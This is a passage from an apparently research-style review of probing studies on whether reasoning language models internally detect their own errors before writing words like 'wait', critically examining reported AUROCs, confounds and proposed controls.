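The comparison is uneven because the reasoning model's probe was trained on intermediate answers, with about six labelled chunks per problem. The instruct model writes one short solution, so its probe was trained only on final answers and had far fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by also testing the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, where it still did better. But the amount of training data and the text before the answer still differed. Hidden states can reflect more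 evidence after a long trace in which three methods agree than after a single short solution.

The instruct model is also the wrong baseline for measuring what training added, because the reasoning model was made from the base model, and instruction tuning may have weakened whatever the base model represented. A fair test would give the base, instruct and reasoning models the same written solutions and train each probe on the same number of answers.

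### Prediction after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* shows that a probe can predict the outcome almost as soon as the model starts to write, before there is any mistake to detect. The experiment used 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, with linear probes trained at fixed numbers of tokens into the response. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.84.

Much of this could be difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. So about 73% of its right answers, but only 18% of its wrong ones, came from easy problems. Somebody who knew nothing except whether a problem was easy or hard could therefore reach an AUROC of

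$$0.5 + \frac{0.73 - 0.18}{2} \approx 0.77.$$

After four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. After 32 tokens, it scored 0.84 and 0.76. The probe therefore detects more than whether a problem is easy or hard, though each group still mixes two difficulty levels and several subjects.

Another complication is that generation stopped at 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Qwen3-8B failed on about 620 problems, so many of the failures may be traces that ran out of tokens. If so, the probe would partly be predicting which solutions are long.

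Kirin tested the early hidden states of a small model against a baseline that included question difficulty. The hidden states added little to predictions across questions, although they could still separate two attempts at the same question. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) used an even earlier state, at the last token of the question, and found that simple linear classifiers could separate questions a reasoning model would solve from those it would not.

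In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of its AUROC on the full trace. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the first-step AUROC was 0.686. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the scores of successful and failing traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41, but in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 during the reasoning.

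The growing gap fits an error signal better than a difficulty signal, because mistakes accumulate while a problem's difficulty is fixed from the start. But the gap could also grow because the model's estimate of that difficulty gradually improves. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know where each trace went wrong and whether the gap opened there.

### The jump when the answer settles

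In *Do Large Language Models Already Know the Answer Before They Finish Thinking?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues ran a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 500 MATH problems, extracted its current answer at every step, and labeled the step correct if that answer was right. A linear probe on the hidden states separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.945, and a small neural network reached 0.983. The probability of the model's most likely next token, a common measure of its confidence, reached only 0.563.

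They then located the point where the right answer settles, defined as the earliest step after which the answer is right for at least half of the remaining steps. In 264 problems with such a point, the average probe score rose from 0.113 just before that point to 0.564 at it, while the next-token probability fell only from 0.875 to 0.855. In one trace from a smaller model, the right answer settled at step 4 and the probe score rose at once, but the model continued for another 23 steps.

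The jump is large, but it was measured on the same 500 problems used to train the probe, so its size is probably exaggerated. The AUROCs don't have this weakness, because Ge and colleagues tested those probes on separate problems.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. Only about 10% of the 7-billion-parameter model's steps counted as correct, and many of the others presumably come from the part of the trace where the model is still calculating. A probe could therefore do well by recognising that the model has just reached an answer, whether or not it is right. A good control would be to measure the probe's score when a wrong answer settles. If the score jumps just as much there, the probe detects commitment to an answer, but if it stays low, the probe detects something closer to correctness. Ge and colleagues define the settling point only for right answers, so their measurement of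 the jump doesn't include this case.

Another limitation is that the probe uses the hidden state at the first token of each step, which in these traces can be "Wait" or a word like "So" that introduces a conclusion. The results therefore can't show what the model represented before it wrote that word. A probe on the last token of the previous step would avoid this problem, but it might still pick up the word the model is about to write, so it would need controls for that leakage.

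### Reading which answer the model will give

Some probes predict what the answer will be, not whether it is correct. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before instruction-tuned models began to reason. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also studies when the answer becomes fixed.

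A probe that predicts the model's answer can be perfectly accurate without any information about errors. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, a probe that correctly predicts all 100 answers still doesn't show which 30 are wrong, because it outputs "yes" whenever the model will answer "yes", whether or not that answer is right.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed the answer in over half of the cases, far more often than steering along unrelated directions. This suggests that the early state influences the answer. When steering led to a wrong answer, the models sometimes made up false premises and sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow from correct ones. This shows that a model can produce reasoning to fit a wrong answer without correcting it.

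An answer probe could still help researchers find an error signal if they compared its output with the text. Suppose the model has written "398" and a probe on the next hidden state predicts 408. The model's internal answer then differs from its written one, which is a much more specific reason for "wait" than general doubt. The comparison would have to use answers produced during the reasoning, since the probes of Cox and colleagues read only the state before it begins.

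### Does the score fall where the reasoning goes wrong?

More recent work on open models can be used to test whether a correctness probe responds at the right step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the model from many points along each wrong trace and counted how often the continuations reached the right answer.

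This let them sort the failures into three groups. On some problems, the model had almost no chance even from the start. In other traces, which they call near misses, it could still have recovered at every point they tested. The remaining traces had a fatal step, after which the success rate never rose above 10% again.

The main probe, trained on whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, only slightly higher than that of a classifier using simple features of the text (0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger). At the end of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong traces, the probe still rated the answer as probably right in 81% of those with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses.

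The probe detected near misses better than traces with a fatal step, which weakens the case that such probes detect mistakes. A trace with a fatal step has presumably gone wrong in a definite way, while in a near miss the model may still be uncertain, so the probe may be picking up uncertainty more than error. Some of the probe's failures have simpler explanations. Most of its training traces were correct, which pushes its scores up, and for about half of the traces the state used for the final step came from an earlier step.

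Subhnil and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained another probe on the same hidden states to predict how often continuations from each point of the wrong traces succeeded. This probe gave lower scores to traces with a fatal step than to near misses. The two probes differed in several other ways, so their labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, low scores from two correctness probes can mean different things, so a test of what triggers "wait" could turn out differently depending on which probe the researchers use.

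In the larger model, the main probe's score was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, which is some evidence of a response at the fatal step itself. The smaller model showed no detectable difference, but it had about a tenth as many traces to compare. Each step also contained at least 400 tokens, so the error and a later "wait" could fall within the same step. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace.

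The fatal step also isn't necessarily the first mistake. If a model writes 398 and then corrects it to 408, the trace remains recoverable, so the mistake doesn't count as the fatal step. These corrected mistakes are the cases in which an error signal might have triggered a reflection.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller model, a 3-million-parameter transformer trained on a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model might multiply 6 by 75, abandon that branch, write an explicit marker for going back, and then compute 10 × 50 − 75. A program can label every step exactly by checking whether the target is still reachable from the remaining numbers.

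Probes for whether the final answer would be right started above chance and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers also looked for directions in the hidden states that represent whether the target is still reachable. The cosine similarity between these directions and the ones for correctness peaked at around 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. So in this model, whether the answer will be right and whether the current position is sound are related but separate pieces of information. Most probes on larger reasoning models are trained on the correctness of answers, but a reflection in the middle of a calculation would need information about the current step.

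None of these experiments covers closed commercial models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't normally access. Larger open models may represent correctness more clearly. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), the average squared error of a correctness probe fell from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. But the probe's error also tends to fall when a model gets more answers right, because its successes become easier to guess.

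## Could the probe, or the model, be responding to wording instead of error?

Zhang and colleagues' probes read the final layer at the end of an answer, often just before "Wait". The model picks its next word from the same layer. It has an output vector $u$ for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores "wait" by computing

$$\ell_{\text{wait}} = u_{\text{wait}} \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state, which most models rescale first. A higher score, or logit, makes the word more probable. A linear probe computes almost the same thing, $w \cdot h + b$. If "wait" tends to follow wrong answers, training can push $w$ towards $u_{\text{wait}}$ (with the sign reversed if the probe predicts right answers). The supposed correctness probe then reads the word that the model is about to write.

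This leakage can produce a fairly good score. Suppose a model's next word is always fixed by the end of an answer, and that word is "wait" after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A probe that detects only the next word would have an AUROC of $0.5 + (0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.70$. From that score we could conclude only that "wait" is more common after wrong answers, which we could also learn by counting words in the traces.

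Zhang and colleagues' published counts allow a rough estimate of how much a probe could gain from detecting that the model is about to stop reasoning. By the previous section's estimate, their Llama model stopped after about 18% of its right answers and 8% of its wrong ones. A probe that used only this signal would reach an AUROC of about 0.55, far below the actual 0.84. The choice of marker could leak more information about correctness, because "to confirm" presumably follows right answers more often than "wait" does.

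### Controls for the planned word

One control is to compare only answers with the same logit for "wait". If the probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones, it must be using information other than the planned word. If it fails, we learn little, because the control can also remove the error signal. In the invented model A, for example, the error signal alone sets the probability of "wait". Among answers with the same logit, the signal is either on for all of them or off for all of them, so the probe's score drops to 0.5, which is chance, even though the model detects errors.

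Another control is to probe earlier layers, where the model may not yet have planned its next word. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues found that the most predictive layer in nine models was anywhere from 25% to 96% of the way through the network. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it was layer 12 of 28. A probe that works best so early is probably detecting more than the next word.

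A layer early enough to lack the planned word may also be too early to contain the error. In most of the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, a probe could recover the correct sum only from higher layers. A middle layer may already contain the planned word. A researcher can check this by training a second probe on that layer to predict whether "wait" comes next. If probes can predict correctness from the layer but not "wait," the planned word can't explain the first probe's result.

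Yuan and colleagues' prompts include a simpler safeguard. The prompts told the models to number their steps, so the heading of the second step should almost always follow the end of the first. The next word is then the same whether the first step is correct or faulty. But this rigid format also makes the models less likely to produce the spontaneous "wait" that we want to explain.

### Markers earlier in the text

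A probe can also pick up markers that the model has already written. In a chain such as "Wait, wait", the first "wait" is probably the best predictor of the second. Kou and colleagues found that about 12% of the uses of "wait" continued such a chain in the OLMo-3 base model, and 21% did after zero-RL.

Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, had an even larger effect. When Kou and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6, the final OLMo-3 model's rate rose from about 12 to 76.5 uses per thousand tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. Its errors can hardly have become six times as frequent, so it is more likely that one "wait" in the text makes another probable, and that less random sampling makes it harder for the model to leave the loop.

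Hedges can help a probe in the same way. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether two ordinary instruction-tuned models would solve mathematics problems. It compared probes on the models' hidden states with BERT, a small language model trained on the text alone. Half of the solutions were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On multiple-choice algebra problems answered by Mistral-7B, BERT's accuracy rose from 60.1% with only the question to 71.8% with the full solution. Given between 40% and 90% of the solution, it did about as well as the probe. Afzal and colleagues noticed that wrong solutions often included claims that the question was faulty, such as "there seems to be a mistake in the options provided". BERT may simply have learned to recognize such phrases.

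These hedges can follow a real discrepancy, such as when the model's result is not among the options. But a probe that responds to the hedge detects the discrepancy only through what the model has already written about it. Researchers studying what triggers a reflection should therefore look at the text before the first marker or hedge in each trace. They could also replace earlier markers with a neutral opener, such as the "Next," that Kou and colleagues used in their training experiments, and then remeasure the probe's score and the marker rate.

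### Sentence ends and unfinished answers

Position alone can make a probe look very good at predicting "wait". Kou and colleagues found that almost 90% of the occurrences in OLMo-3 open a sentence. Suppose a researcher compares hidden states just before "wait" with states from random places in the text, where perhaps 5% of tokens end a sentence. A probe that recognises only sentence ends would then have an AUROC of

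$$0.5 + \frac{0.90 - 0.05}{2} = 0.925.$$

The comparison states should therefore also come from sentence ends, at similar points in the response and preferably after the same token.

During zero-RL, the share of occurrences of "wait" written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. A study that counted only this form would miss most of the later occurrences and label the states before them as cases without a reflection.

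The format of the prompt may affect whether a model reflects. After zero-RL, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 17.10 times per thousand tokens on grade-school word problems but 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Kou and colleagues gave the MMLU-Pro questions with the official prompt, which shows the model worked examples first. The subject matter also differs, so the prompt may not fully explain the gap. Still, the gap seems too large to come from a difference in the number of errors.

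Unfinished solutions can also give a probe an easy cue, and may have done so in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. Yuan and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens, and their main probes read the last token, so a probe could recognise some failed solutions by detecting that they were cut off.

Yuan and colleagues report their highest AUROC, 0.977, for Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 53% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute the high AUROC to more orderly error representations in large models. Unfinished solutions would explain both this AUROC and the low accuracy, but this is a guess, because the paper gives no count of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding unfinished solutions.

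### Hard problems

Afzal and colleagues also probed the models before they wrote anything. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 76.4% across three problem sets. BERT, given only the question, reached 53.5% to 69.1%. Much of what the probes predicted could therefore be predicted from the wording of the question.

On olympiad problems, the probe was 76.4% accurate before the first token and 75.9% accurate after the complete solution. The solution therefore added nothing the probe could use, and the probe may have been detecting the problem's difficulty throughout. On the algebra problems, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.4%, so the solution did add usable information.

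To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only problems with both kinds of solution allow this comparison. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, $d$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table uses this conversion.

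| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with both outcomes | $d$ within problems | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | not given | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the effects for the ordinary models as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match their table. Still, three of the four show a moderate difference, so the probes for those three models seem to detect something about the individual attempt as well as the problem.

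For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the AUROC of 0.956. Most of that score probably came from differences between problems. The comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because right and wrong attempts may be hard to tell apart on borderline problems, which a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model is the only reasoning model in the table, and its probe gave slightly higher error scores to the correct solutions. The difference is not statistically detectable (p = 0.447), but this is weak evidence that no difference exists. A rough 95% interval for $d$, calculated from the p-value, runs from −1.1 to 0.5 and nearly includes the effect in Qwen2.5-3B. This control therefore does not settle the question for the kind of model that writes "wait" most readily.

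Comparing solutions to the same problem doesn't control for wording. A wrong attempt may be longer than a right one, use a different method or contain more hedges. A convincing test would have to match the solutions on these features too.

### What a word counter misses

Yuan and colleagues compared the first-step probe described earlier with a classifier that used only the words in the same step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787 and the classifier had one of 0.590. They conclude that the model conceals an awareness of its errors, because its hidden states reveal more than its text does.

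The size of this gap is uncertain because the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The low end is only about 0.04 above the text classifier's score, which is also uncertain. The paper also lists 89 problems for the 0.787 result in one table and 200 in another.

The text classifier is also a weak baseline. It uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears and gives less weight to words that are common everywhere. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "8 − 5" from "5 − 8". It also treats numbers as unrelated symbols and can't check a calculation. The model it is compared with has a good deal of mathematical ability, so a gap of 0.20 could easily appear even if every mistake were visible in the text.

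One of the paper's examples shows such a mistake. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks for the weekly total. Qwen2.5-3B correctly computes 52 × 5 = 260, but then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and answers 7,800. The probe gives this solution an error score of 0.932, while the model rates its own confidence at 5 out of 5. Yuan and colleagues point out that the solution contains no hedging or other surface cue. But a reader can still find the error from the text alone, because the question asks about a week and the solution multiplies by 30. A classifier that only counts words would probably miss it, because "30" also appears in many correct solutions.

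Right and wrong solutions didn't differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained, and at most 1% contained hedges. So the probe probably wasn't just responding to these features.

BERT processes text better than a word counter, but it doesn't seem to follow mathematical reasoning well either. On the Chinese school problems that Afzal and colleagues gave to Llama, BERT's accuracy fell from 66.2% with the question alone to 62.4% with the full solution. A better comparison would use a language model about as good at mathematics as the one under study, fine-tuned to predict success from the same first step.

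If this stronger reader matched the probe, the probe might still be detecting a real error signal, but any competent reader could get the same information from the text. If the stronger reader did worse, the hidden states would contain something it couldn't infer from the text, such as which method the model was about to try. Researchers could also give one model's solutions to another model and probe the second model's hidden states. If that probe worked equally well, it would be picking up a property of the text, not something specific to the model that wrote it.

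To test whether a probe relies on wording, we would still need the baseline described earlier, which recognises phrases but is poor at mathematics. A classifier based on word counts is a crude version, and BERT may be a better one.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their mathematics probes on multiple-choice commonsense questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on those questions. A probe that had learned a general signal for error should have transferred better. The mathematics probe may have learned features specific to mathematical text, or the model may represent errors differently in each subject.

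### How much a probe can memorise

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn associations that the model doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. For example, "run" might always get tag 12. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

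Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

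A similar control for a correctness probe could assign random labels to answers, for example always counting "408" as right and "398" as wrong, whatever the problem. If the probe learned these labels and applied them to new traces, its success on the real task might come partly from memorising which answers are usually right. A second version could give all solutions to the same problem one random label. A probe could learn these labels only by identifying the problem, so its results would be misleading if solutions to the same problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

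Two papers criticise selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so performance on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't lose credit for it. This objection matters less for correctness probes, since few people would count remembering that 408 is usually right as detecting errors.

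Memorisation probably doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' results. For Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe did slightly better than a small neural network, and 20 training problems were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.956 in cross-validation. Afzal and colleagues' probes had three hidden layers and 10,000 training examples, so a control task would be more useful there.

Using a simple probe does not rule out the other confounds, because one linear direction is enough to detect a planned "wait", the end of a sentence or the difficulty of a problem.

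### An error detector that compares digits

Even if a probe accurately reads the model's error detector, that detector may respond to superficial features. The attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in small models compare written digits, and two examples show when this comparison works.

Suppose a solution contains "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B processes these numbers one digit at a time. When a solution is correct, the heads attend strongly from each digit of the final answer to the digit in the same position in the sum. Here both numbers start with 1, but their second digits are 3 and 6, so the attention between the second digits is weak. The model can use this mismatch to judge the solution invalid. The comparison doesn't show which number is wrong, and in this case the final answer is right.

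If the same solution gives Jane 16 apples instead, both pairs of digits match, and the model usually misses the error.

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised in mathematics, correctly classified about 99% of the pairs of faulty and correct solutions when the two numbers in the faulty solution disagreed, but only 3.4% when both were the same wrong number. A test that used only mismatched numbers would therefore make the model look nearly perfect at detecting arithmetic errors. Even the best of the four models, Phi-3-Mini, correctly classified only 41.0% of the pairs with repeated errors.

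Digit matching could also cause false alarms. In "5 + 8 = 13. Jane gives away 3 apples and has 10 left", the sum and the final answer differ, but the solution is correct. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't include such problems, so we don't know whether the models would flag them as wrong. A test of error detection should include correct solutions where these numbers differ as well as faulty solutions where they match.

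Digit matching could make imitated reflection useful. When a model has written only "17 × 24 = 398", it has no second result to compare. If it then writes "Wait, let me check" out of habit and calculates 408, digit matching can detect the mismatch. A second "wait" after 408 would follow a real discrepancy, unlike the first. A study that counted both as the same kind of event would obscure what triggers reflection.

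### A restart triggered by visible text

A model that writes "wait" after its hidden states are disturbed may also seem to have noticed the disturbance. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they steered it towards body positions while it answered a question about probability. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

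To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of such responses into new runs without steering, as if the model had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% of the matched runs with steering. With neither the off-topic text nor steering, it restarted in none of 7,892 responses. The visible text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model didn't need to detect the steering.

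The text really was off topic, and the model must have registered in some way that it didn't fit the question, so the result doesn't mean that the restarts were imitated. But we can't infer that the model monitors its internal states just because an internal disturbance came before the restart. The disturbance may have changed the text, and the text may then have triggered the restart.

The same test is less useful for ordinary mistakes. If we copy a wrong calculation into a new run of the same model, the model computes the same hidden states from it, including any error signal. The copied text would trigger "wait" as often as the original did, whether the cause was the error or the wording. We can separate the two causes with an edit, such as changing 398 to 408.

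### Revision without words

Some models can change an answer without writing anything, so reflective wording can't be triggering the change. These latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in hidden states instead of text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. The model was trained with different numbers of passes, so Cui and Ye could read its answer after every pass.

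They gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a revision when the model favoured one answer for at least three passes in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and ended with the second. This happened in 32% of cases. One question was how people classify starfish, given that they aren't fish. The model first settled on "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

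In 72% of the revisions, the model gave up the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Superficial similarity to the question therefore seems to have influenced its first choice, even though the model wrote no words of its own. The new answer was correct in 52% of the revisions.

These results show that a language model can revise an answer without a "wait" to prompt it, but they are much weaker evidence of an error signal. The model may never have represented "fish" as wrong. Evidence for "echinoderm" may have built up more slowly until it outweighed the evidence for "fish". In Fleming and Daw's terms, this could be a change in the first-order evidence, with no separate evaluation of the answer.

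To tell whether errors trigger the revisions, we would need to know how often the model abandoned right answers as well as wrong ones. Cui and Ye's breakdown of the abandoned answers covers only the three wrong options, whose shares add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown omits those cases.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to models that reason in text. Cui and Ye tested one fairly small model on short multiple-choice questions. A model that writes out its reasoning takes its earlier words as input at every step, so an earlier "wait" can influence it in a way that has no equivalent in the latent model. It might revise some answers internally before writing "wait", and others only because writing "wait" led it to check.

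## Do models reflect more often when their internal confidence is low?

A model's hidden states might contain information about correctness without that information affecting how often the model reflects. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reflection varies with internal confidence in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux (MMLU below), a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

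Their probe predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. A linear probe on a single token was right only about 32% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four options. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In its basic form, it computes

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \bar h_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i,$$

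where the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts. A linear classifier then turns $\bar h_t$ into a probability for each option, and the highest of the four serves as the model's internal confidence. The researchers trained the probe on responses cut off at random points, so that it would work anywhere in a response. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, it was 88% accurate on average across positions. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so it wasn't simply memorising.

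They also split each response into paragraphs, which they call steps, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label three kinds of "inflection point". A backtrack corrects earlier reasoning, a realisation is a new insight that changes the direction of the reasoning, and a reconsideration expresses doubt about what came before.

### Fewer changes of course in confident responses

Boppana and colleagues counted a response as highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. On MMLU, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses met this condition, as did 124 of 514 GPT-OSS responses. The table gives the number of inflection points per step.

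| Type | DeepSeek-R1, confident | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as frequent in the less confident responses. The paper's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. A less confident response may not contain a large shift, since the model's confidence may have started at 85% and risen slowly. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, is more cautious in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, which reports half as many inflections in the confident responses.

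The total number of inflection points fits the abstract's wording better than the rate per step does. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the confident responses contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the inflection points. These responses made up 41% of the total, so they were also shorter on average. Most inflection points occur in less confident responses, partly because those responses contain most of the steps.

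The comparison is also partly circular. Suppose a response starts with 95% confidence in option B, and the model then writes "wait", rechecks a detail and moves to option C. The probe's confidence in B falls during the recheck, so the response counts as less confident because of the reflection. Sorting responses only by their starting confidence would avoid this problem.

Confidence also has more chances to fall below the threshold in longer responses. If it had a 1% chance of falling below 90% at each step, 82% of 20-step responses would stay above it, but only 37% of 100-step responses would. Since harder questions tend to need longer responses, the less confident group probably contains more of them. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't remove this difference in difficulty.

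It's also unclear how many ordinary uses of "wait" the labels include. Gemini's instructions were to label only genuine changes of course, so it may not have counted a "Wait, let me double-check" that confirmed the answer. In *Oops, Wait*, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model gave "Wait" an average probability of 15% to 26% as the first word of a new paragraph. The models and problems differ, but the labels mark only 0.038 inflection points per step, which suggests that they leave out many reflections. Reflections that confirm an answer are the most likely to be habitual, so leaving them out could make reflection look more closely tied to confidence than it is.

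Finally, the probe measures the model's belief about the answer rather than detecting errors, so a response can count as less confident before the model has made any mistake. The probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, so low confidence goes with more wrong answers, but the twofold difference could still come entirely from doubt about which option to choose.

### Timing within a response

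If a fall in confidence triggers reflection, reflections should come soon after it. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by at least 20 percentage points, and checked whether an inflection point followed within 10 steps. They compared this with stretches that had no such shift. They also tested whether shifts tend to follow inflection points.

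For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as frequent after a shift, while shifts were hardly more frequent after an inflection point. This is consistent with a change in belief leading to the reflection, but the pattern didn't hold on GPQA.

The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. According to the main text, the order is reversed, with inflection points coming before shifts on both question sets. But in the appendix, reconsiderations on MMLU followed 59% of shifts and appeared in only 35% of windows without a shift. On GPQA, inflection points were more likely when there had been no shift.

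The results also depended on the minimum shift size and the window length. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the association was strongest when a shift had to be at least 50 points and the window was 2 to 10 steps long. For GPT-OSS, it appeared mainly with a window of one step. Boppana and colleagues report no consistent local relationship between reflections and shifts in confidence.

Shifts and reconsiderations would be somewhat associated even if timing played no role. A highly confident response can't contain a 20-point shift, because its confidence stays between 90% and 100%. All the windows after a shift therefore come from less confident responses, where reconsiderations are more common. At the rates in the table, this alone would make reconsiderations about 1.2 times as frequent after a shift. The twofold difference is larger, but it could still arise if some questions produce both more shifts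 and more reconsiderations. Comparing windows from the same response would rule this out.

Ten paragraphs is also a long delay for a trigger, since a signal in the hidden states that makes "wait" likely should do so within the next few tokens. Reading a probe once per paragraph is too infrequent to determine whether belief changed before or after the word. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about Python syntax. At step 38, it considers how Python 3 differs from Python 2, and the probe's favoured answer changes at about the same time. The change in belief may have caused the reconsideration or resulted from it.

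### "Wait" in wrong solutions

Low confidence tends to go with wrong answers, so a weaker form of the hypothesis predicts more markers in wrong solutions. *Oops, Wait* reports this pattern for the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, where the average probability of "Wait" after a paragraph break was 25.8% in wrong solutions and 15.4% in correct ones. For QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" is the word most strongly associated with wrong solutions, and "Wait" is not in the top five. Which marker is associated with wrong solutions therefore seems to depend on the model's training.

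The same study also asked the models for their confidence in each solution and compared it with the balance between words typical of correct solutions and words typical of wrong ones. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00. Some were exactly 0.9000 or 1.0000, which suggests that each correlation was calculated from five or six group averages. Averages can correlate perfectly even when individual solutions vary widely, so these results don't show that confidence predicts the wording of a single solution.

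### Changes of strategy during training

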